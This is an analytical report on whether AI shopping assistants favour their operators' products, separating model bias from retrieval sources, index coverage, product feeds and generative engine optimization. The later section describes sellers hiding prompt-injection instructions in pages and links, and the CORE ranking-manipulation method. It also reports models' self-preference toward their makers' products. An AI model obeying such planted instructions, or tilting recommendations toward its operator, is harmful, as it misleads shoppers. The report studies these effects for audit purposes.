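# Separating model bias from retrieval sources and generative engine optimization in product recommendations

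## How a shopping assistant reaches a recommendation, and what operator favouritism means

An AI shopping assistant is a chatbot that answers questions such as "which smart speaker should I buy?" by naming products, often with prices and links. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also do this, and the companies behind them have their own products to sell. These companies have both a motive and the means to put their own products at the top of the list. But a product can also reach the top because the web pages the assistant read praised it, because a seller wrote those pages to win recommendations (generative engine optimization, or GEO), or because the search index contained much more about it than about its rivals.

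The raw claim of operator favouritism usually looks like the one from 5W, a public relations firm that sells AI visibility work. 5W's *AI Companies AI Visibility Index 2026* (2026) divides the rate at which an assistant recommends its parent company's models by the average rate in four other assistants, and calls the result "self-citation lift". The lift is 2.0 for ChatGPT, 1.7 for Gemini and 1.2 for Claude. A promotional write-up, Everything PR News' *Every Major AI Assistant Recommends Its Parent Company More Than Rivals Do*, calls this "a measurable thumb on the scale". But those lifts cover only recommendation questions. The same calculation on 5W's table of company shares for all its questions gives 1.43 for Claude and 1.36 for ChatGPT, which reverses their order. In the same table, Perplexity, an AI search engine, names the Chinese lab DeepSeek 1.7 times as often as the other assistants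 do, even though Perplexity is not DeepSeek's product. 5W acknowledges that it cannot separate live search from training data, and it does not control for any of the other causes.

### Memory and retrieval

A language model can get a product's name from its training or from something it has just read.

Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Whatever the model can then state without looking anything up is its parametric memory. Nobody can inspect this memory directly to see what it holds about a given speaker. It covers nothing after the date of the last training text, and it generally holds more about a much-discussed product than an obscure one. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) lists product lines, endorsements and consumer sentiment among the things a model has learned to associate with a brand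 name.

An assistant can have information about a product without recommending it. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, reports a preprint by Sharma on 112 startups. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when the question named them, but mentioned them in response to only 3.32% of open questions such as "what should I use for this?" The figures for Perplexity were 94.3% and 8.29%. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that six models also left out large, established brands when the prompt named only a product category. In the paper's examples, describing the buyer's goals and constraints could bring an omitted brand back in, and direct probing showed that a model could have information about a brand it rarely recommended. If an assistant never mentions a rival's speaker, that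 alone doesn't show that it lacks information about the speaker or that the speaker is being suppressed.

Retrieval, by contrast, happens while the user waits. The system runs a search and adds what it finds to the model's input, next to the question. These pages, snippets and product data are called the retrieved context. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so a page that shaped today's answer may play no part in tomorrow's. Much of the retrieved material comes from third parties. In *How Large Language Models Source Brand Reputation Across Languages and Markets*, Zatuchin (2026) analysed 167,551 citations in AI answers about 128 brands and classed 85.7% of them as third-party sources. He concludes that the sources determine what the model says. This goes slightly beyond his data, because citations are only indirect evidence of what shaped an answer.

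### One question, step by step

Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant and also makes a smart speaker. A user asks the assistant for a good smart speaker for a small kitchen, under $100. We can use ChatGPT as a model for this hypothetical assistant because OpenAI's help pages describe how it handles questions like this.

The system first decides whether to search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information. In an audit by Schulte and colleagues, which Martinez reviews, 57.8% of ChatGPT's runs did not use web search, but the questions were a small Swiss set, and a question with a price limit may well trigger a search more often. When the system uses neither web search nor a product feed, the speaker recommendation comes from the model's parametric memory.

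When ChatGPT searches, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, reviews the first results and may then send narrower queries. Saved facts about the user can also shape these queries. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones. For the kitchen speaker, the query might be "best smart speaker under $100" or the name of the operator's speaker plus the word "review", and the two would return very different sets of pages.

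The search tool then matches the query against a search index, a stored collection of pages or products it can return. The company that runs the assistant may not own the index. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as a search engine that may receive the queries. A page can also be missing from the index without the operator having left it out. Amazon blocks OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect pages for an index, and Digiday's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT was using deal-tracking sites to identify Amazon's products and prices. Some product data comes directly from sellers instead of the open web. OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* lists Target, Best Buy and Wayfair among the retailers that have connected to its system, and Shopify's catalogue is already integrated.

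A search can return more pages than the model will read, so the system next selects some and orders them. The order matters even among the selected pages. Martinez names topical relevance and position in the context as the most reproducible influences on what an answer cites; one experiment he reviews ran 252,000 trials on six models to separate such factors. The ranking rules are mostly private, but OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* discloses some of those for merchants, including availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller of the item. Favouring makers and primary sellers is sensible for most goods, but for the kitchen speaker it would also raise the operator's own shop in the list of places to buy it, even if nobody planned that.

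Content deals may also affect the order, though the evidence is thin. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Plays Favorites With 20+ Publishers* relays an analysis by David Konitzny of the firm Peec AI, in which summaries from OpenAI's partner publishers filled 70% of the top three places in ranked lists. The analysis rests on one researcher's reading of a configuration and a sample of 1,000 cases, and OpenAI has not commented. The article's author also runs an agency that works on brand mentions.

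Finally, the model writes the answer, drawing on its parametric memory as well as the retrieved pages. According to OpenAI's shopping page, the factors that determine which products appear include responses the model generated before it considered any new search results. They also include structured data such as price and description, other third-party content, and OpenAI's safety standards and product policies.

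These steps all run inside a deployment layer, which is everything the operator adds around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question), the tools the model can call, the skill descriptions that explain what each routine is for, and the product feeds. An instruction in that layer can affect any of the steps. For example, "Prefer our own devices where suitable" could change the queries, the ordering and the final wording at once.

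### The same steps in symbols

Martinez writes the process as four functions. We can shorten them by writing $x$ for the inputs that matter throughout: the query $q$, the user's state $u$ (language, location, history, account), the engine $e$ and the time $t$. Each $g$ is a procedure that turns the inputs in brackets into the output on the left.

$$A = g_{\text{act}}(x, \varepsilon_A)$$

$$R = g_{\text{ret}}(x, W_t, \varepsilon_R)$$

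$$\pi(R) = g_{\text{rank}}(x, R, \varepsilon_K)$$

$$(Y, C) = g_{\text{gen}}(x, \pi(R)_{1:k}, \varepsilon_Y)$$

The first line is activation, where $A$ equals 1 if the system searches and 0 if it does not. This depends on everything in $x$ and on chance, $\varepsilon_A$. Every line has its own $\varepsilon$ because the same question asked twice can produce different results at any stage. The second line is retrieval, where $W_t$ is the web that the engine can reach at time $t$ and $R$ is the set of pages it returns. Ranking turns that set into an ordered list, $\pi(R)$. The subscript $1{:}k$ in the last line keeps the first $k$ items, which enter the model's context. The generator uses them to produce the answer $Y$ and its citations $C$.

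The notation includes rewriting the user's question in $g_{\text{ret}}$, and includes both parametric memory and the deployment layer in $e$, without giving any of them a separate symbol. That is adequate for a survey of how publishers get their pages cited, but a dispute about favouritism is largely about what $e$ contains, so the model needs to be separated from the material wrapped around it. A fixed-context test helps in part by giving every model the same $\pi(R)_{1:k}$, so that differences in searching and ranking cannot explain a difference in the answers. Martinez points out that holding $R$ fixed measures an effect conditional on retrieval, not the effect of the whole pipeline.

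He also splits the chance that an answer cites a given page into three factors:

$$p_{\text{cited}} = p_{\text{search}} \times p_{\text{found}} \times p_{\text{used}}$$

The first factor is the chance that the system searches, the second is the chance that a search finds the page, and the third is the chance that the model cites the page once it is found. A page that the model would very likely cite may still rarely appear, because searches seldom find it.

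Products differ from pages in one respect, since an assistant can recommend a speaker without searching for anything. The chance of a recommendation therefore has two branches:

$$\Pr(\text{rec}) = \Pr(A=0)\Pr(\text{rec} \mid A=0) + \Pr(A=1)\Pr(\text{rec} \mid A=1)$$

Ratios like 5W's can therefore show a lift even when two assistants differ only in how often they search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both recommend the operator's speaker in 60% of answers from memory and in 20% of answers after a search. The operator's assistant searches 40% of the time and the rival's 90%. The operator's assistant then recommends the speaker at a rate of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the rival's at 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. The lift is 0.44 / 0.24 ≈ 1.8, close to what 5W reports for Gemini.

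### Operator, tilt, favouritism

The operator is the company that makes or runs the assistant. Often one company does both. Where two are involved, the maker trained the model and the deployer offers it to customers.

A tilt is the measured difference between how often an assistant recommends a product and the rate set by a stated benchmark, whatever the cause. If the speaker appears in 44% of answers and the benchmark is 30%, the tilt is 14 percentage points. The size of the tilt depends on the benchmark, and a neutral one is hard to find. 5W used rival assistants, whose makers sell competing products. If Gemini overrates Google's models at the expense of OpenAI's, ChatGPT's lift rises even though ChatGPT has not changed. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) used performance tests as the benchmark instead and measured rank, not frequency. It audited models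 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that they ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than test results would justify, with OpenAI's showing the strongest tendency. This is a better test of the raw claim, and the effect is much smaller than "twice as often" suggests, but it does not establish what causes the tilt.

Operator favouritism is a tilt toward the operator's own or affiliated products that is due to the model or to the operator's choices about the assistant's training, instructions, tools, feeds and ranking rules. The operator's ordinary marketing on the open web does not count, since rival assistants can read it too.

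The definition of operator favouritism doesn't require intent. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that, in word-association tasks, models overwhelmingly paired positive attributes with their own names, companies and chief executives. When researchers gave some models a false identity, the models favoured that identity instead of their true one. If this carries over to product advice, a deployer could tilt recommendations towards X just by writing "you are an assistant made by X" in the system prompt, without meaning to favour X.

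*Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) models a subscription platform, such as Netflix, that offers its own content alongside other companies' content. Recommending its own content strengthens the platform's position in future bargaining, while recommending whatever looks better in advance raises the value users expect from the service. The platform favours its own content or outsiders' content depending on which incentive is stronger. AI assistants differ from Netflix, but the result is another reason not to infer the direction of a bias from the company's interests.

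Company statements are also limited evidence about favouritism. An earlier wording of OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* said that product results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". In November 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* reported that the phrase had been removed; the page now says that the results are not ads and describes how ChatGPT selects them. AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* offered what it called the cynical take, that OpenAI is making room for partnerships to influence recommendations. That may be true, but removing the phrase does not show that partnerships influence recommendations, and neither version of the page provides measurements of what ChatGPT recommends.

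The distinction between maker and deployer matters most when a retailer builds its shopping assistant on another company's model. If the assistant keeps recommending the retailer's house-brand speaker, the retailer's prompt and product feed are the first places to look, because the model's maker has no stake in that speaker. If the assistant also keeps recommending the maker's own products when asked about AI subscriptions, training becomes a more likely cause. The retrieved pages may still explain either pattern without any favouritism.

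| Step | How the operator's product can gain share | Is it the operator's doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | The assistant answers from memory more often, and its training text covered the product heavily | The decision rule is. The amount of public text about the product mostly is not |
| Writing queries | The query already names the product | Yes if the model or its instructions put the name there; no if the user did |
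| Retrieving pages | The index holds more about the product than about its rivals | Yes if the operator's index or feeds leave rivals out; no if rivals block the crawler or the web simply says more about the product |
| Retrieving pages that sellers wrote for AI systems | Promotional text gets into the context and sways the answer | Not as favouritism, even when the operator's own marketing staff wrote the text |
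| Selecting and ordering | Pages or listings that favour the product come first | Yes if the operator sets the ranking rule; no if an outside search provider's order passes through unchanged |
| Writing the answer | The model picks the product although the pages support a rival equally well | Yes on the definition, as an effect of the model; a model with no tie to the operator may do the same for any famous brand |
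| Deployment layer, at any step | A system prompt, tool or skill description steers toward the product | Yes, and specifically the deployer's |

The effects of these causes add up, and they can also cancel out. Suppose the operator's speaker is new and the index holds few pages about it, which lowers its result by 10 percentage points against the benchmark, while the model's preference for its maker's name adds 10 points. The measured tilt is zero even though the favouritism is still there, and it will show once the index holds more pages about the speaker.

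## Tilt from web pages, search indexes and product feeds

Retrieval can tilt a recommendation in two ways. Web pages may favour a product, or the search tool may find only some of those pages. Either one changes the retrieved context before the model generates its answer.

The two are easy to confuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the web holds 200 pages that recommend the operator's kitchen speaker and 100 that recommend a rival's, and the search tool can find them all. A search that samples these pages evenly will return two for the operator's speaker for every one for the rival's. Now suppose the web holds 100 pages for each speaker, but half of the rival's pages sit on sites that block the assistant's crawler. The search again returns two to one. In symbols,

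$$\frac{r_o}{r_v} = \frac{n_o}{n_v} \times \frac{c_o}{c_v}$$

where $r$ is the number of favourable pages the search returns, $n$ is the number on the web, and $c$ is the share of them that the search tool can find. The subscripts stand for the operator's speaker ($o$) and the rival's ($v$). The first case is 2 × 1 and the second is 1 × 2. A model that follows the balance of the pages it reads will answer the same way in both cases, so the answers alone cannot reveal which fraction is responsible.

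### What the pages say

Researchers often sort web sources into three types: "brand" pages, which companies publish about themselves, "earned" coverage in independent media and review outlets, and "social" pages written by users. In *Navigating the Shift* (2026), Google's results were fairly balanced, with 41% earned, 34% social and 26% brand sources, while AI engines favoured earned sources over social ones. The AI engines' mix also changed more than Google's with the purpose of the question. Earned sources made up 59–86% of their citations for questions about weighing up options, such as "which speaker is best?", while brand sites made up 52–68% for questions about making a purchase, such as "where can I order one?"

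*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) reported that earned media made up 92.1% of AI search results for consumer electronics in the United States. Google's results for the same sector included 32.9% brand and 15.4% social content. A speaker that professional reviewers like but ordinary owners complain about would do better in the AI search than on Google, even though both draw on the same web.

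Many reviewers whose coverage counts as "earned" make money when readers buy. *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018), a study of YouTube and Pinterest, describes affiliate marketing, in which an author publishes a tracked link and the merchant pays the author a cut of each sale made through it. A written list of the best smart speakers can use the same arrangement. The list's author earns nothing from a free product or one whose maker has no affiliate programme. This gives authors a reason to leave such products out, but it doesn't show how often they do.

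The term "third-party" can also mislead, because it covers competitors' websites. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) tracked brands across AI search engines and found that the most cited class of pages was commercial websites belonging to other businesses, including direct competitors. The brand's own domain supplied only 2.9% of citations, and technology and business media supplied 3.8%. A competitor's blog is a third-party source for the tracked brand but a brand page under the three-way scheme above. A high third-party share, like the 85.7% that Zatuchin found, therefore does not by itself show that independent reviewers shaped the answers.

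The same study found that listicles, which are ranked or numbered lists of products, were the most cited type of page, and that engines reuse a single list across many prompts. If an editor ranks the operator's speaker first and forty different prompts lead to that list, the forty answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty independent ones.

The amount of coverage a brand gets also seems to affect whether an assistant mentions it. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 questions to the web and app versions of four Chinese assistants: Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. For each answer, they checked which brands from the cited pages appeared in the text. Only 8.3% did, but the rate rose from 2.1% for brands in one cited page to 59.9% for brands in eleven or more.

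A brand that many pages mention is usually also famous, so the model might have picked it from memory anyway. Zhen and colleagues partly address this by controlling for how often each brand appeared overall, and the association remained (the odds ratio went from 2.71 to 2.87). But frequency in their data is only a rough proxy for what a model learned in training, and several pages may mention a brand because it suits the question. They fairly describe their results as conditional associations. About 13% of the brand mentions in the answers had no match in the cited pages, so those pages do not account for every mention. Zhen and colleagues work at a company research institute that shares its name with Aidso, the AI-search monitoring tool that collected the data.

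### The YouTube case

*How Search Grounding Biased an LLM Against YouTube*, published by the search consultancy DEJAN in June 2026, gives an example in which the effect of page content could easily be mistaken for a model's bias against a competitor. It describes asking Claude for a platform to quickly start a webinar with a camera and screen sharing, record it and let an audience join. Claude searched the web and suggested StreamYard, Livestorm, Zoom, Riverside and Zoho. It mentioned YouTube only as a place StreamYard can send a broadcast. YouTube belongs to Google, which competes with Claude's maker, Anthropic, so someone looking for bias could have cited that rivalry as the motive for leaving YouTube off the list.

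When the author asked about YouTube directly, Claude warned that activating live streaming can take up to 24 hours. It also claimed that screen sharing needed separate software, and suggested pairing YouTube with StreamYard or a similar tool. The author then checked Claude's sources, which were Livestorm's and StreamYard's blogs, Zoho's own pages and many "best webinar software 2026" lists. When he told Claude to use only official Google sources, it found a help page describing a Share Screen button in YouTube's browser tool and withdrew its claim about screen sharing. In a fresh session, he allowed only each product's official documentation. Claude now described YouTube as free, with no cap on viewers and built-in screen sharing, and mentioned the activation delay only as a minor footnote.

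The corrected claim about screen sharing is the strongest part of the case because anyone can check it, but the error could have come from training as well as from web pages. The author points out that YouTube's browser tool lacked screen sharing for years, so Claude may have learned the outdated fact in training and then read pages that agreed with it. He also notes that in the fresh session he restricted the sources and asked for even-handedness at the same time, so either change could have improved the answer. Because each maker writes its own official documentation, restricting the sources this way removes fair criticism along with a rival's spin.

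The post overstates its case in one place. It describes Claude's answer about YouTube as opening with the activation delay, but the quoted answer opens by calling YouTube free, with an unlimited audience and automatic recording. The delay was also relevant to someone who wanted to start quickly. The evidence is one anecdote from a search consultancy, with no repeated runs and no second model. It makes the sources a plausible explanation for that conversation but doesn't show how often rivals' pages have this effect. A better test would give the same vendor pages to Google's Gemini. If Gemini also passed over YouTube, bias against Google would be a poor explanation.

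### Which pages the search can find

Two assistants that receive the same question rarely show the same sources. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real product questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each, from the Netherlands. On average, the two assistants shared 5.4% of the domains they displayed, measured as the number of domains in both lists divided by the number in either. In 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. An assistant may read pages that it doesn't display, as the paper notes, but with so little overlap, rival assistants probably read different pages. This is a serious problem for ratios like 5W's.

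Assistants from the same company differ too. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above the search results) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average overlap between any two was 0.11 to 0.18, and only 0.06 to 0.08 for keyword searches from Amazon's retail site. Repeated runs of the same system agreed far more, so randomness can't explain the difference.

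An ordinary Google search is a poor guide to what an assistant retrieves. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) issued 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026. According to the summary in *User First Intelligence* (2026), nearly 30% of the domains cited in the overviews did not appear on the accompanying first page of search results. The queries were not mainly about shopping, but *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) also concludes that classic search rankings are not a proxy for what AI engines retrieve.

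Some of the gaps come from websites that block crawlers. A site can do this with robots.txt, a public text file that lists the crawlers it wants to keep out. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 4.0% of the sites it examined blocked Google's main search crawler, while 6.5% blocked the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT users and 6.1% blocked Anthropic's equivalent. These differences are small, but *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. If the same is true of established product reviewers, which the study did not test, the pages left for an assistant to read would be more promotional than the web as a whole.

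A single large site can affect which other sources an assistant cites. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports figures from the agency Tinuiti showing that the top 100 e-commerce sites made up 34% of citations in Microsoft's Copilot in July 2026. That was more than triple their share in Google's AI Mode and more than eight times their share in ChatGPT. Tinuiti attributes this partly to Reddit blocking Copilot's crawlers, which leaves more room for retailers. If Tinuiti is right, Copilot's apparent preference for retailers is partly the result of Reddit's decision.

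Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to retrieve sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though the overviews could still access the content. Google might show these sites less because they block the crawler, or the sites might differ from others in ways that affect their ranking.

A paid licensing deal can give one AI operator access to a site that blocks the others. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found news outlets that blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, which they allowed because of a licensing agreement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google both have deals for real-time access to Reddit's data, and that a partnership with the publisher Axel Springer makes Business Insider's content available in ChatGPT. If an assistant favours a product because a licensed outlet praised it, both the publisher and the operator contributed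 to that result.

### Changing the search tool

The most direct evidence of how the search index affects recommendations comes from changing the search tool while keeping the same model. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, audited about 37,000 runs of OpenAI and Anthropic models on 215 commercial prompts. They sorted 533 brands into five tiers, from category leaders such as Salesforce down to regional companies. For part of the audit, they replaced the model's native search (the tool its maker supplies) with either Exa, which uses neural retrieval, or Brave, which uses conventional keyword search. Both replacements returned results in the same format as the native tool and had the same limits on queries and results.

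| Brand tier | Appears in a relevant search | Overlap of recommendations, native and Exa | Found only through Exa or Brave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 77% | 0.83 | 14% |
| Established challengers | 60% | 0.75 | 16% |
| Mid-market brands | 23% | 0.58 | 38% |
| Long-tail specialists | 8% | 0.56 | 60% |
| Regional brands | 3% | 0.50 | 56% |

For example, two lists of six brands each that share four have an overlap of 0.50, because four brands are in both lists and eight are in at least one. The overlap column covers only Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low reasoning effort. Brave has no overlap figures and contributes only to the last column, which pools several models.

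The evidence that the choice of index hardly matters to large brands is stronger than the evidence that it determines whether small ones are recommended. When the same team repeated an identical prompt, the recommendations overlapped by only 0.50 to 0.61. The figures for mid-market, specialist and regional brands fall inside that range, so ordinary variation between runs could produce much of the drop. The comparison isn't exact, because the baseline covers whole lists while the table covers one tier at a time, which tends to raise overlap. The native-versus-Exa figures also have no confidence intervals, and Jack and colleagues call the results for the two lowest tiers directional. The last column has a similar weakness, because using two outside tools gives a rarely mentioned brand extra chances to appear.

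Another result from the audit more clearly supports the role of the index. Once a specialist brand had surfaced in the search results or the answer, the models recommended it 25–36% of the time, close to the 25–41% for category leaders. Specialists mostly lost out because they didn't surface at all. These brands may surface mainly for prompts that suit them, which would inflate their rate, but the result still doesn't suggest that the models reject small companies that surface.

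For market leaders, changing the whole provider seems to alter the list more than changing the search tool does. The overlap for leaders was 0.83 when Claude was switched from native search to Exa, and 0.635 between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, each with its own native search, although the two figures come from different sets of runs. Poor index coverage is a more plausible explanation when an assistant omits a little-known speaker than when it omits a market leader.

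All four authors work at a company called Unusual. The paper recommends marketing measures for each tier of brand and mentions "customer-facing claims", so the company has a commercial interest in the finding that different brands need different kinds of help. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

### Product feeds

Retailers that connect a product feed to ChatGPT can send promotions as well as catalogue data, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform*. Shops without a connected feed depend on what ChatGPT finds on the web. The Decoder left open whether ChatGPT systematically favours connected retailers.

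The feeds appear to have become more important since then. Profound, a company that sells AI-visibility tools, reported in *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode* that feed retrieval rose about 6.5-fold after the release of ChatGPT 5.6 and overtook web search as a source of product recommendations in shopping mode. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*, reported that the visibility of stores also changed. Such a shift could cause a brand to be recommended less often even if web content about it stayed the same. But the release brought both a new model and more feed retrieval, so comparing recommendations before and after it cannot show which of the two changed them.

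Feeds can also make it look as though advertisers are buying recommendations. According to Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT*, retailers can now use the catalogue behind their unpaid results to generate labelled ads that appear below the answer. A retailer that joins to advertise will also give ChatGPT accurate prices and stock levels for its unpaid answers. An auditor might then find that ChatGPT recommends advertisers more often, when the cause is their better feeds. To separate the effect of advertising from the effect of feeds, the auditor would need to compare advertisers with retailers that supply feeds but do not advertise.

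### When the operator controls the index

In 2026 Jellyfish, whose Share of Model tool tracks AI recommendations, compared three assistants across eight product categories and four countries. Digiday published the toy results in *In Graphic Detail*. Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, showed toys from 177 brands, and nearly all the toys came from Amazon's own store. ChatGPT recommended 24 retailers, and Google's AI Mode recommended 37.

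These are counts of shops, and 177 is a lot of brands. The result shows a strong tilt toward Amazon as a place to buy toys, but not that Amazon's own-label products did better than anyone else's. A toy maker that sells through Amazon may have no reason to complain. The tilt hurts other shops and any brand that Amazon doesn't stock.

Amazon's assistants have ways to reach other shops. The announcements cited in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) include merchant feeds for a programme called Shop Direct and a "Buy for Me" feature for buying from other brands' sites. Few toy sellers may have joined, which would partly excuse Amazon, but it still decides how its assistant uses these features and how high the products from them rank.

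Some Chinese assistants show a similar tilt toward their operators' own platforms. Zhen and colleagues found shopping cards (clickable product listings inside an answer) on only two of the eight interfaces they studied, the app versions of Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. The Qwen app's cards mostly led to Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, and answers with Taobao cards cited an average of only about 0.4 sources. The web version of Qwen had no cards, and its cited domains overlapped with the app's by just 0.19. In the Doubao app, a single domain supplied 28.6% of citations, which the researchers link to the ecosystem around Douyin, ByteDance's video platform.

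Grossman and colleagues found that Google's generative search tools retrieve significantly more content from Google-owned websites than its traditional search does. This tilts the sources toward Google and may send it more traffic. It doesn't establish that Google's own products get recommended more, because a video reviewer on a Google-owned site can praise Amazon's speaker.

In the two-to-one example, the search tool finds only half of the favourable pages about the rival's speaker. The rival may have blocked the crawler, as Amazon does with OpenAI's. The operator may rent an outside index that happens to cover the rival poorly. Or the operator may have limited the search to its own store, which lists only some of the rival's products. In each case $c_v$ is one half, and the retrieved pages and the answers can be identical.

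Responsibility for the tilt depends on its cause. If a rival blocks crawlers, the rival is responsible. Poor coverage in an outside index is a confounder, meaning something other than favouritism that produces the same pattern. Limiting the search to the operator's own store is a choice about tools and feeds, so it counts as operator favouritism when it tilts recommendations toward the operator's products. More data on the answers will not separate these explanations. An investigator needs facts about the index, such as the rival's robots.txt file, the contract with the search provider or the rules for which listings the operator accepts.

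The operator bears some responsibility for gaps in an outside index because it chose the index. Suppose it learns that its supplier misses half of the rival's pages and that it could switch to a better supplier at little cost, but it stays because its own speaker is selling well. Keeping the gap is then a decision, even though the gap began as an accident and its size has not changed. Every index has gaps, and no operator can fix them all, but a known gap that favours the operator and would cost little to close should be classed with the store restriction.

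Amazon could answer that shoppers who open its assistant expect to see what Amazon sells, just as customers in a department store expect to see that store's stock. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of deception, but it also changes the benchmark. The tilt toward Amazon's store is almost total when measured against the whole toy market, and necessarily zero when measured against Amazon's own catalogue. Either way, Amazon chose the restriction. A fixed-context test would not detect it, because the test removes the operator's restriction along with the accidental gaps.

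## Text that sellers write to be recommended

Sellers write many of the pages that a shopping assistant reads, and some now write with the assistant in mind. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named this practice generative engine optimization (GEO). The older practice of search engine optimization tries to move a page up a list of links, but GEO has more goals. According to *SafeGEO* (2026), owners may rewrite a page so that an AI system retrieves it, cites it, summarises it or recommends what it describes.

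### From clearer writing to hidden instructions

GEO covers a wide range of practices. The maker of a kitchen speaker might add its dimensions and the music services it supports, in plain sentences that answer buyers' questions, which also helps human readers. The maker might instead claim that the speaker sounds "40% richer", a figure nobody measured, or publish reviews by customers who don't exist. In the most extreme cases, the page contains instructions for the model to recommend the speaker, often where shoppers can't see them. This is a form of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model should treat only as information. Researchers have studied most of these practices. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) lists work on style edits, text built to raise a product's rank, sellers who optimise against each other, and defences.

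Martinez proposes four tests for when optimisation becomes manipulation. The facts and their qualifications must still be true after the seller rewrites the page. Readers must be able to verify the statistics, reviews and references. The page must not contain hidden commands to the model. Finally, the seller must disclose the page's commercial purpose and not invent faults in competitors.

A rewrite can fail these tests even if no one intends fraud. One of the methods Aggarwal and colleagues tested was to have a language model add statistics to a page. In their example, the model added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots at work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

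An auditor also can't easily tell from the text alone whether someone has optimised it. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an optimised page can stay faithful to the original facts, and that the features GEO adds, such as statistics and citations, are also features of good pages. The paper defines an attack by its intent, which an auditor usually can't observe.

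Hidden instructions are easier to classify, and ordinary companies use them. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) cites a February 2026 Microsoft report of 31 companies in 14 industries trying to bias AI recommendations through instructions hidden in links.

### When the operator's own pages are the best written

A company that builds AI models may know more than most sellers about what models respond to. If its marketing staff write a better page for its kitchen speaker than rivals write for theirs, its assistant may recommend the speaker more often. Other assistants that read the page may do the same, but someone who tests only the company's assistant will just see it promoting the company's own speaker. Whether the page could plausibly explain that result depends on how much writing alone can change a recommendation.

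The 2023 experiment is the source of the claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of the five pages, and measured how much of the answer cited it. Their main measure for page $i$ was

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_i} |s|\, e^{-\text{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S} |s|}$$

where $S$ is the set of sentences in the answer, $S_i$ is the set that cites the page, $|s|$ is the number of words in a sentence and $\text{pos}(s)$ is its position. The exponential gives later sentences less weight. After rescaling so that the five pages' shares added up to 100%, an unaltered page had 19.3%, close to the fifth that equal treatment would give. Adding quotations was the best method and raised the share to 27.2%. That is a relative gain of about 41%, or 7.9 percentage points.

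All five pages were already in the context, so the experiment didn't test whether GEO helps a search tool find a page. It also measured citations, not recommendations, so an answer could draw more on a speaker maker's page and still recommend a different speaker. Only about 10% of the queries concerned transactions such as purchases.

*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring recommendations. It paired each of 13,746 shopping requests, based on Reddit posts, with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the requests, a language model rewrote one listing without seeing the request and had to keep to the facts. Another model then ranked all ten listings.

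With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, eleven of fifteen prompts based on popular advice about generative engine optimization did worse than a one-sentence request to improve the product's ranking. Rewriting a listing in an advertising style lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model. An automated search for better prompts improved results for 63 of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranking model, but much of the improvement only made up for the original prompts' poor results. When GPT-5 did the ranking, none of the fifteen improved prompts raised a listing by more than 0.11 places on average. The largest gain with any of the five ranking models was 0.67 places.

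Jin, Zeng and colleagues report a far larger effect from their method, CORE, in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). They took the last of ten products in an Amazon search and added text to its description. Without the added text, the product never reached the top five. With the best form of added text, it came first in 80.3% of cases on average across four models and 15 product categories.

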